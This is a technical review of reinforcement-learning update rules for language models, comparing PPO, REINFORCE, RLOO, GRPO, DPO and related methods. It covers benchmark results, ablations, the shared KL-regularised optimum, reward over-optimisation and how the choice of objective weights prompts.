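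By default, μ-GRPO discards a whole completion if its advantage is negative and any token's ratio falls below the threshold. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models. It reduced total training time by a factor of 1.53 on average and 2.2 for one model, though Tian and colleagues describe the speed-up as around twofold.

Li, Zhou and Lan found a related failure when they ran DLC without refreshing the engine. Two of the three Qwen3-1.7B runs fell below the initial model's accuracy and produced answers of about 26 tokens. The problem was visible only in the policy's own completions. The KL divergence measured on the engine's text did not reveal it, because the policy had shifted to tokens that the engine rarely produced.

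The number of updates is a poor measure of staleness unless the learning rate is the same. When Li, Zhou and Lan halved the learning rate, the policy followed the same path in twice as many steps. Tolerances of 1,024 updates in one study and 11 in another are therefore less contradictory than they look. The effective sample size of the ratios is a better guide to when to give the engine new weights.

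## What happened when the rules were compared on the same task

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO became the standard update rule for RLHF because the influential early projects used it. In 2024 they compared it with completion-level REINFORCE, which by their account no one had yet tried for aligning large language models. Later studies compared more algorithms and moved from learned rewards to rewards based on checking answers.

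### REINFORCE and PPO on preference rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues used two tasks. In TL;DR, the model writes a short summary of a Reddit post, and in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH), it writes the next reply in a conversation with an assistant. They trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on both tasks and Llama-7B on HH. For each pairing of model and task, all methods started from the same fine-tuned model, and those that needed a reward model used the same one. The policy-gradient methods took two gradient steps per batch.

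GPT-4 then judged the trained models on 1,000 test prompts. It compared each summary with a reference summary, and each HH reply with the reply human annotators preferred. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the trained model's text.

| Method | Completions per prompt | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per reply (HH, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
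| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the annotators' preferred and rejected texts, without a reward model or new completions. The token-level policy gradient uses a learned baseline at each token but no importance ratio or clipping.

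With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2. PPO's 3.1-point deficit to REINFORCE on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence, but its deficits of 8.7 and 23.3 points on HH are far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The table gives one result per setting and no spread across random seeds. Variation between runs could be considerable, since RLOO with Pythia on HH did four points worse with four completions per prompt than with two.

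REINFORCE and the token-level policy gradient differ mainly in their baselines. REINFORCE uses a running average, while the token-level method uses a critic. The critic brought no measurable benefit on TL;DR or on HH with Pythia, and the Llama result was three points lower with it. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that modelling partial completions is unnecessary in RLHF. The models' replies averaged 40 to 60 tokens, which leaves little room for the expected reward to change partway through, so the result may not apply to long reasoning.

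With four completions per prompt, RLOO beat REINFORCE by 6 to 9 points. This lead comes from both RLOO's baseline for each prompt and the extra data, since it learns from four times as many completions in the same number of steps. A REINFORCE run with four times as many prompts per step would show how much of the lead comes from the baseline.

### A comparison with equal numbers of completions

The best-controlled comparison in the paper is between RLOO and RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples several completions, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. Both methods used the same number of completions per prompt and the same number of steps. RLOO had the higher win rate in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points.

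With two completions per prompt, the reason is easy to see. Write $y_+$ for the one with the higher reward and $y_-$ for the other. RLOO's gradient is

$$\frac{r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)}{2}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big)$$

If two completions receive rewards of 3.0 and 2.9, the update is multiplied by 0.05 and the policy hardly changes. If the rewards are 3.0 and 1.0, the multiplier is 1. RAFT imitates the better completion equally strongly in both cases and learns nothing from the worse one, so when the rewards are close, a small error in the reward model can change which completion it imitates.

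Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the rewards. Larger amounts of noise lowered RAFT's training reward much more than RLOO's. When they strengthened the KL penalty by raising its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.25 and above, RAFT got a lower reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference model.

### Which part of PPO caused the loss

PPO adds an importance ratio and clipping to the token-level policy gradient, and it normally sets the GAE parameter $\lambda$ below 1. Ahmadian and colleagues varied these parts separately with Llama on the HH dataset.

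The runs used $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Training reward was highest at 1 and fell with each reduction. Even at 0.95, the final score of a 50-token reply enters the first token's advantage with a weight of only $0.95^{49} \approx 0.08$, so the advantage depends heavily on the critic's predictions. In these runs, the bias from errors in those predictions evidently hurt training more than the extra noise at $\lambda = 1$.

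Removing the clip did no harm, and if reward changed at all, it rose slightly. Removing the importance ratio did no harm either. On average, the clip had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in each batch. This is unsurprising with two gradient steps per batch, because the clip can act only on the second. The ablation shows that PPO does not need a clip when it hardly reuses its data. It does not cover heavier reuse, where Çağatan and colleagues saw training collapse at eight epochs even with the clip.

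The ablations suggest that $\lambda$ accounts for much of the 20-point gap between PPO and the token-level policy gradient on Llama, since the clip and the ratio made little difference. If so, a PPO user could close much of that gap by changing only $\lambda$. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF, which is a broader claim than this evidence supports.

### Doubts about the PPO run

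Llama trained with PPO gave replies averaging 16.5 tokens, roughly a dozen words. GPT-4 picked the more helpful reply, and one that short will often lose to one that explains something. Across the five policy-gradient runs with Llama, the win rate rises with every increase in average length. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect length, either because longer replies were more useful or because GPT-4 favoured them. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against people's.

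Very short output can also indicate a faulty run. Yuan and colleagues later saw PPO shorten its completions when the critic started from a reward model and $\lambda$ was 0.95. The same cause might explain the short output here, but only a run with a differently initialised critic could confirm it. Ahmadian and colleagues describe tuning only the learning rate, trying two values for PPO and three for RLOO. All methods ended up with the same learning rate, so RLOO did not benefit from the extra value. However, PPO has a critic to train and more settings that can go wrong.

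In Ahmadian and colleagues' table, DPO beats PPO by 30 points on HH with Llama, but two other groups found PPO ahead in 2024. Shusheng Xu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found this on tasks from dialogue to competitive programming. They attributed PPO's success to normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Hamish Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found PPO ahead by up to 2.5 per cent in mathematics and 1.2 per cent in general use. The studies used different data and models, so their results can't be compared directly, but a 30-point loss to DPO is not typical of PPO.

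Ivison and colleagues also changed the preference data, which made a larger difference than changing the algorithm. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent. Comparing update rules on a single dataset therefore leaves out better data, which may be the most effective way to improve the model.

In Ahmadian and colleagues' table, PPO came closest to REINFORCE on TL;DR. There is further evidence from this task that PPO works when implemented carefully. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Shengyi Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's earlier TL;DR results with Pythia models and documented more than 20 implementation details. None of these three studies tested REINFORCE, so they weaken the case against PPO but don't show that it is better than REINFORCE.

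### Seventeen algorithms with equal search budgets

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) addressed unequal tuning by giving each of seventeen algorithms the same search budget on TL;DR and HH. They used more than 3,500 training runs in all. For each algorithm, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and a third setting that depended on the algorithm. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the win rates below compare each trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

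| Algorithm | TL;DR, 2B reward model | HH, 2B reward model | TL;DR, 7B reward model | HH, 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 62 | 64 | 67 |
| DPO, with new completions | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | 53 | 55 | 56 | 59 |

REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by 7 to 12 points in all four columns. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the difference between two methods has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Together, the four columns are fairly convincing evidence that REINFORCE with a baseline did better than PPO, though they share models and tasks and so are not independent experiments. The differences between GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline are small enough to be due to chance.

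Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge, a larger Gemma model, is right about 70 per cent of the time. If its errors are random, a model that is better on every prompt would win only about 70 per cent of comparisons, and a true gap of 10 points between two methods would shrink to 4. Random errors therefore make real differences between algorithms harder to detect. Errors that favour a particular style, such as longer text, could create false differences, which using more prompts would not remove.

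The results in their table suggest that PPO's main problem was its critic, although they blame its trust region, which they consider too restrictive for language models. The actor-critic method has no clip, yet it scored within two points of PPO in every column. If the clip were the main problem, the actor-critic method should have done about as well as REINFORCE. Both weak methods use a critic's predictions to estimate advantages, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding about $\lambda$.

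An equal search budget also favours algorithms with few settings. The learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature are most of what a developer can adjust in REINFORCE. The search covered the same three settings for PPO but left out its clip range, $\lambda$ and the number of passes over each batch. For REINFORCE with and without a baseline, the best learning rate on every task was $10^{-7}$, the lowest value searched, so lower rates might have worked better. The benchmark is a good guide to how these methods perform with modest tuning on a small model, but it cannot show how well PPO performs when its own settings are tuned too.

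### PPO and GRPO on checked answers

Tasks with verifiable rewards need no judge, because training and test scores both come from checking the answer. These tasks also tend to involve longer completions, where the critic has more to predict and can make more errors.

Daya Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO in the supplementary material to their 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, on mathematics problems with each method. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at the common default of 0.95, but came close to it with $\lambda$ at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues, at a different laboratory, found the same pattern with a different model and preference rewards. The remaining argument for choosing GRPO over PPO is mostly that it needs no critic, which saves memory and tuning.

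Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, used each of the three methods to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then tested the trained models on four general benchmarks. The starting model, training data, software library and evaluation program were the same for all three.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
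|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, BBH contains a mix of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many subjects. PPO and GRPO are within about a point of each other on all four. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so even DAPO's 2.5-point lead over GRPO on that benchmark is only a little larger than the standard error of the difference. DAPO's lead on MMLU-Pro is too large to come from the choice of questions, but the table shows no repeated training runs, and a second run could give a different result.

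DAPO differs from GRPO here in three ways. Its clip has a higher upper limit, it weights every token in a group equally instead of averaging within each completion first, and it has no KL penalty. The table does not show the effect of each difference separately. It also reports DAPO in its most favourable form, which omits dynamic sampling, one of the two components in DAPO's name. Lian had found that dynamic sampling added more than 25 per cent to the time per step without improving accuracy.

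Lian's explanation for that finding is doubtful. Lian assumes that dynamic sampling can discard the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. But DAPO replaces a whole prompt when all its completions earn the same reward, and keeps both the right and wrong answers to the other prompts. The finding may still hold for this small model and task.

Lian's tuning experiments show that a setting can matter more than the choice of method. GRPO did best with a KL coefficient of 0.0075 or 0.01 and clearly worse with 0.04, the value DeepSeek had used for a 7-billion-parameter model. A researcher who copied that value without checking it might have ranked GRPO last. Increasing the completions per prompt from two to four improved accuracy, but going to eight added little. With PPO, a bonus for higher entropy reduced accuracy over the 520 training steps.

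### Performance ceilings and speed of learning

A comparison at the end of a short run can favour a method that learns quickly and then stalls. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted a curve to each run and compared the curves. If $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_C$ the pass rate on held-out problems, the curve is

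$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The ScaleRL study trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using 16 completions for each of 48 prompts per step. Every 100 steps, it measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same source. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Three repeats of the final recipe, also called ScaleRL, gave pass-rate ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, and the study used this figure as the margin of error for other runs.

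The experiments compared three losses that don't use a critic. DAPO clips each token's probability ratio, GSPO clips a single ratio for the whole completion, and CISPO caps each token's ratio and uses it as a weight on the REINFORCE gradient. Each run took about 4,000 GPU-hours and changed one part of a simple starting recipe. CISPO and GSPO had much higher performance ceilings than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

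A second set of experiments gave a different result. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into ScaleRL, then put back one original choice at a time and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Replacing CISPO's loss with DAPO's left the ceiling about the same and changed only how fast training approached it. The fitted slope $B$ was 1.77 with DAPO and 2.01 with CISPO. If the two curves had the same midpoint, reaching 90 per cent of the possible gain would take about 16 per cent more compute with DAPO.

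Numerical precision probably explains much of the contradiction. MiniMax had found that numerical differences between the inference engine and the trainer were especially large in the model's final layer, and Khatri and colleagues adopted its fix of computing that layer with 32-bit numbers. This raised the ceiling of the starting recipe, which used DAPO's loss, from 0.52 to 0.61. The first comparison of losses used a recipe without this fix, whereas ScaleRL includes it. Removing the fix from ScaleRL also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, because CISPO is less sensitive to these differences. DAPO's low ceiling therefore seems to come from combining its clip with inaccurate ratios. Either switching to CISPO or computing the final layer with 32-bit numbers was enough to avoid it.

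Other parts of the training recipe affected the result less than is often assumed. Performance was similar whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all. It was also similar with 8, 16, 24 or 32 completions per prompt when the total number of completions per step was fixed. Larger batches and higher limits on answer length slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance plateaued, so both would have looked worse in a short comparison.

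Khatri and colleagues held the model, data and compute equal, so their comparison is the strongest evidence on critic-free losses. It provides little evidence about PPO's critic. One setup is called "PPO-off-policy", but the name refers to taking several updates on each batch of older completions, and its advantages come from group means. The three repeats also cover only ScaleRL, and a less stable recipe could vary by more than 0.02.

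### Completions per prompt under three update rules

RLOO and GRPO need several completions per prompt to compute a baseline, while PPO can work with one. The number of completions is therefore part of any comparison between them, and the best number depends on the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this by fixing the total number of completions in a run:

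$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here $C$ is the total number of completions, $B_p$ the number of prompts per step, $n$ the number of completions per prompt and $M$ the number of steps. With a million completions and 32 prompts per step, a run with $n = 16$ takes about 1,950 steps, and a run with $n = 256$ takes about 122. The run with $n = 256$ updates the model less often but has a more accurate gradient at each update.

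Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The model's initial success rate was between 30 and 60 per cent on the easy problems and at most about 6 per cent on the hard ones. Small group sizes $n$ gave the fastest early gains, which then levelled off. The best $n$ rose with the budget up to a limit. On the easy problems with 32 prompts per step, that limit was 512, and going as high as 2,048 did not help. The best values were smaller on the hard problems, because large groups used many completions on problems that the model still never solved.

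More completions mostly raised the share of easy problems that the model solved in all four attempts and the share of hard problems that it solved at least once in four. The ranking of two update rules could therefore depend on whether a researcher measures reliability (all four attempts) or coverage (at least one).

Cheng and colleagues also repeated the sweep with PPO and CISPO, using the same model and problems and 16 to 256 completions per prompt. They report the same trend towards larger $n$ at larger budgets. They did not retune each method extensively, so the results can't reliably establish which rule is best. However, the results show that a ranking obtained at one budget and group size may not hold at another.

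If PPO benefits from large groups even though its baseline comes from a critic, a better baseline cannot be the only reason they help. Cheng and colleagues propose that problems interfere with each other, because an update that improves performance on one can damage performance on another, and that more completions per problem make progress more even. In their runs, small groups left more training problems unsolved than large groups did at the same total number of completions.

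Khatri and colleagues found that the split between prompts and completions hardly matters, but they tried only 8 to 32 completions. The largest gains in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from going well beyond that range, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### What "equal conditions" means

Comparing two methods at an equal value of one quantity usually leaves another unequal. In Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison, RLOO with four completions per prompt gets four times as much data as REINFORCE with one when both run for the same number of steps. If the number of completions is equal instead, the method with larger groups gets fewer updates. A comparison at equal time depends on the software and hardware, and on whether generation or training is slower. PPO takes extra time to train its critic, but this matters less when most of the time goes into generating long solutions.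 VinePPO was slower per iteration than PPO but reached PPO's best accuracy in less time.

The learning rate is another hidden difference. Cheng and colleagues found that it should grow with the square root of the number of completions per step, so going from 1,024 completions to 8,192 would raise it from $1 \times 10^{-6}$ to about $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$. If two methods use different batch sizes and the same learning rate, at least one is probably badly tuned. Regularisation can also mislead, because its effect can depend on the difficulty of the problems. In their experiments, a combined KL penalty and entropy bonus gave the best reward on easy problems but destabilised training on hard ones.

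Tuning effort probably matters most for PPO. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on AIME, standard PPO scored 30 points below GRPO, while PPO with a repaired critic and new $\lambda$ settings scored 6 points above it. Both PPO runs used the clipped objective. A paper's ranking of PPO is informative only if the paper reports the critic's starting point, its pretraining and both values of $\lambda$.

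Repeated runs are the easiest safeguard and the one these comparisons most often lack. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8, which is larger than every gap between PPO and GRPO in Lian's table. Averages can also hide occasional complete failures in a method that usually works. In Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments with outdated completions, one of three importance-sampling runs collapsed, so a single run could have made that method look either good or useless.

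## Why RLHF does not depend on the update rule, and where the separation fails

RLHF means training a policy to earn a high reward based on human preferences, usually minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. REINFORCE and PPO are ways of finding such a policy. Two runs with the same reward model, prompts, reference model and KL coefficient $\beta$ therefore optimize the same objective, even if one improves faster or is too badly tuned to succeed.

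The separation holds as long as the rule's average step follows the gradient of the objective $J(\theta)$. Several popular rules include a division or a penalty term that breaks this condition, and the modified rule usually keeps its original name.

### One pipeline, many update rules

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People chose the better clip from pairs of one- to two-second videos, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Given this model's rewards, Christiano and colleagues considered the rest an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, for which they could use any algorithm suited to the domain. They used A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots. They preferred policy-gradient methods because the reward model kept learning during the run, and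 these methods had worked well with changing rewards.

The objective that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 had no reference model or KL penalty, which became standard only with language models. The human source of the reward is therefore more basic to the definition of RLHF than either of these. Even in 2017, however, the update rule was not fully separate from the reward in practice. They kept settings that worked on ordinary tasks, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which they retuned because TRPO can explore too little when the reward changes.

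OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, and Google's report on its first Gemma models (2024) describes a variant of REINFORCE with a KL penalty. Lambert describes the last of RLHF's three steps as optimising the model with "an RL optimizer of choice".

The same update rules also work without human feedback, so a rule's name doesn't identify the source of the reward. For Tülu 3 (2024), Ai2 trained on preferences with DPO and then on verifiable rewards with PPO. DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) describes using GRPO first on checked answers and later on both checked answers and scores from preference reward models. In other recent reports, MiniMax used CISPO for M1, the Qwen team proposed GSPO, and GLM-5.2's developers returned to a critic with SAO.

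### The optimum that the rules share

For $\beta$ above zero, the best policy is the reference model with each completion's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. To prove this, write $Z(x)$ for the sum that turns these products into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

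Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective for one prompt cancels the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

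The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. This divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, and this target does not depend on the update rule.

Suppose a prompt has two completions, A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal probabilities are $e/(e+1) = 0.731$ for A and 0.269 for B. At that point the KL-adjusted rewards are

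$$1 - \log\frac{0.731}{0.5} = 0.62 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0 - \log\frac{0.269}{0.5} = 0.62$$

At the optimum, the KL-penalized rewards of completions A and B both equal $\beta \log Z$. With the mean as the baseline, every advantage is therefore zero, and REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged whichever completion it samples. PPO with an accurate critic also leaves it unchanged, because every token's prediction error is zero. Without a baseline, REINFORCE's gradient is still zero on average, but the estimate is 0.17 when it samples A and −0.45 when it samples B, so the policy keeps moving around the optimum.

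The proof covers all possible probability distributions, but a real network shares its weights across prompts and may not be able to represent $\pi^*$ for all of them at once.

### How DPO starts from the same optimum

DPO uses the equation that expresses the reward through $\pi^*$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for both completions, cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives a loss that needs no reward model:

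$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the completion the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In the example, a reward difference of 1 means annotators choose A 73.1 per cent of the time. The loss is lowest when the difference inside the brackets is also 1, which happens when the policy gives A a probability of 0.731. DPO therefore reaches the same optimum directly from the annotators' choices.

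*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) groups DPO with IPO and SLiC, which replace $-\log \sigma(z)$ with $(z-1)^2$ and $\max(0, 1-z)$, where $z$ is the difference inside the brackets. These losses do not all have the same minimum, so choosing one also means choosing how far the policy should follow a preference. With the same annotators, IPO's loss is lowest at $z = 0.731 - 0.269 = 0.46$, which gives A a probability of 0.61.

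DPO also needs data that cover the completions the policy might write. Suppose annotators never saw a third completion, C, and the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.585, 0.215 and 0.2 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.2, 0.074 and 0.726, because the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same. An RLHF run with a reward model would score C when the policy wrote it, though the score might be wrong.

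### Best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged. For each prompt, the program draws $n$ completions from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and returns the best. This selection still defines a new probability distribution over answers. If the $n$ draws are practically always different and no two have equal rewards, its KL divergence from the starting model is approximately

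$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} \approx \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula gives a divergence of 0.64 for $n = 4$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. The divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so each further unit requires almost three times as many samples. Repeated completions and ties make the true divergence smaller than these values.

With two completions, best-of-2 gives A a probability of 0.75, which is the exact RLHF optimum for $\beta = 0.91$. With more completions the match is only approximate, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards. It gives the same result for rewards of 1 and 0 as for rewards of 100 and 0, while the closed form would put nearly all the probability on A when the rewards are 100 and 0.

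### Reward over-optimisation under different methods

If the reward determines the goal, a flaw in the reward should affect every method that pursues it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this for PPO and best-of-n. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced them with those of a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT work. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised the policy only against a proxy.

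Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a_1 - b_1 d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}} = d\,(a_2 - b_2 \log d)$$

The constants depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curves peak at $d = a_1/(2b_1)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a_2/b_2 - 1}$ for PPO. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at 60,000.

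PPO required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its decline came later. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods. Their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although PPO peaked somewhat higher. Under both methods, larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

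Two details complicate the separation. Gao and colleagues ran PPO without an explicit KL penalty in most experiments. When they added one, the gold score at a given KL divergence stayed the same, so the penalty affected the score in the same way as stopping earlier. They also suggest that PPO's limit on each step slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to them.

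Rafailov and colleagues then looked for over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. Some of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the data. IPO was the least affected of the three losses, and the 1-billion-parameter model was the most affected of the three sizes.

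Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the causes differ. A reward model gives unreliable scores to unfamiliar text, whereas DPO's loss leaves the probability of such text almost unconstrained. They also found little or no relation between a DPO model's win rate and how accurately its implied rewards ranked the annotators' choices. A developer who replaces PPO with DPO can therefore still over-optimise, and still needs an outside measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

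### Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight of each prompt

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show this for rewards of 1 and 0. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of solving a prompt. The standard deviation of the reward is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With large groups, GRPO's average reward gradient for the prompt is

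$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

REINFORCE raises the average of $p$ over the prompts, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Davis and Recht also analyse rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its correct answers and averages their gradients. This raises approximately the average of $\log p$.

All three functions increase with $p$, so they have the same best policy on a single prompt. They differ when improving on one prompt competes with improving on another. Suppose the policy can improve either from 50 to 60 per cent on one problem or from 1 to 6 per cent on another.

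| Objective | Gain from 50 → 60% | Gain from 1 → 6% | Preferred change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (REINFORCE) | 0.10 | 0.05 | First |
| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO) | 0.20 | 0.29 | Second |
| $\log p$ (rejection sampling) | 0.18 | 1.79 | Second |

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself, and compare the debate to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses $\log p$ as its objective, because $\log p$ is the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which supervised learning maximises. Davis and Recht object that this interpretation requires a single correct answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids the objection by treating the reasoning as a hidden step and only the final answer as the output. This approach suits mathematics better than open-ended writing.

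Real groups are small, and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for any group size. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, with $0 < k < G$, and $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are the average score functions of the correct and incorrect answers, GRPO's update is

$$\hat g = s\,(\bar S_+ - \bar S_-), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

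Here $s$ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor is $s^2$. In a group of eight, a hard prompt with one correct answer gets a factor of 0.33 with the division and 0.11 without it. A prompt with four correct answers gets 0.50 and 0.25. The division raises the hard prompt's weight from 44 to 66 per cent of the evenly split prompt's weight.

Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset, using the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time contribute 13.9 per cent of the gradient without the division and 24.7 per cent with it. In groups of eight, their share rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because most groups on such problems are unanimous and have no gradient. Across the whole dataset, 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous.

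They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the average solve rate on the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Since $s$ never exceeds one half, dividing by $s$ at least doubles each update at a given learning rate, so faster learning may explain part of the gap. The prompts share no weights either, so the simulation could not show whether progress on one prompt harms progress on another.

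Effects in language-model experiments have been smaller. Khatri and colleagues saw similar performance with and without division by the standard deviation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school mathematics problems. Removing division by both the standard deviation and length gave accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 per cent in two runs, compared with 52.6 for standard GRPO. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Average accuracy can also hide the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because it mainly changes which problems improve.

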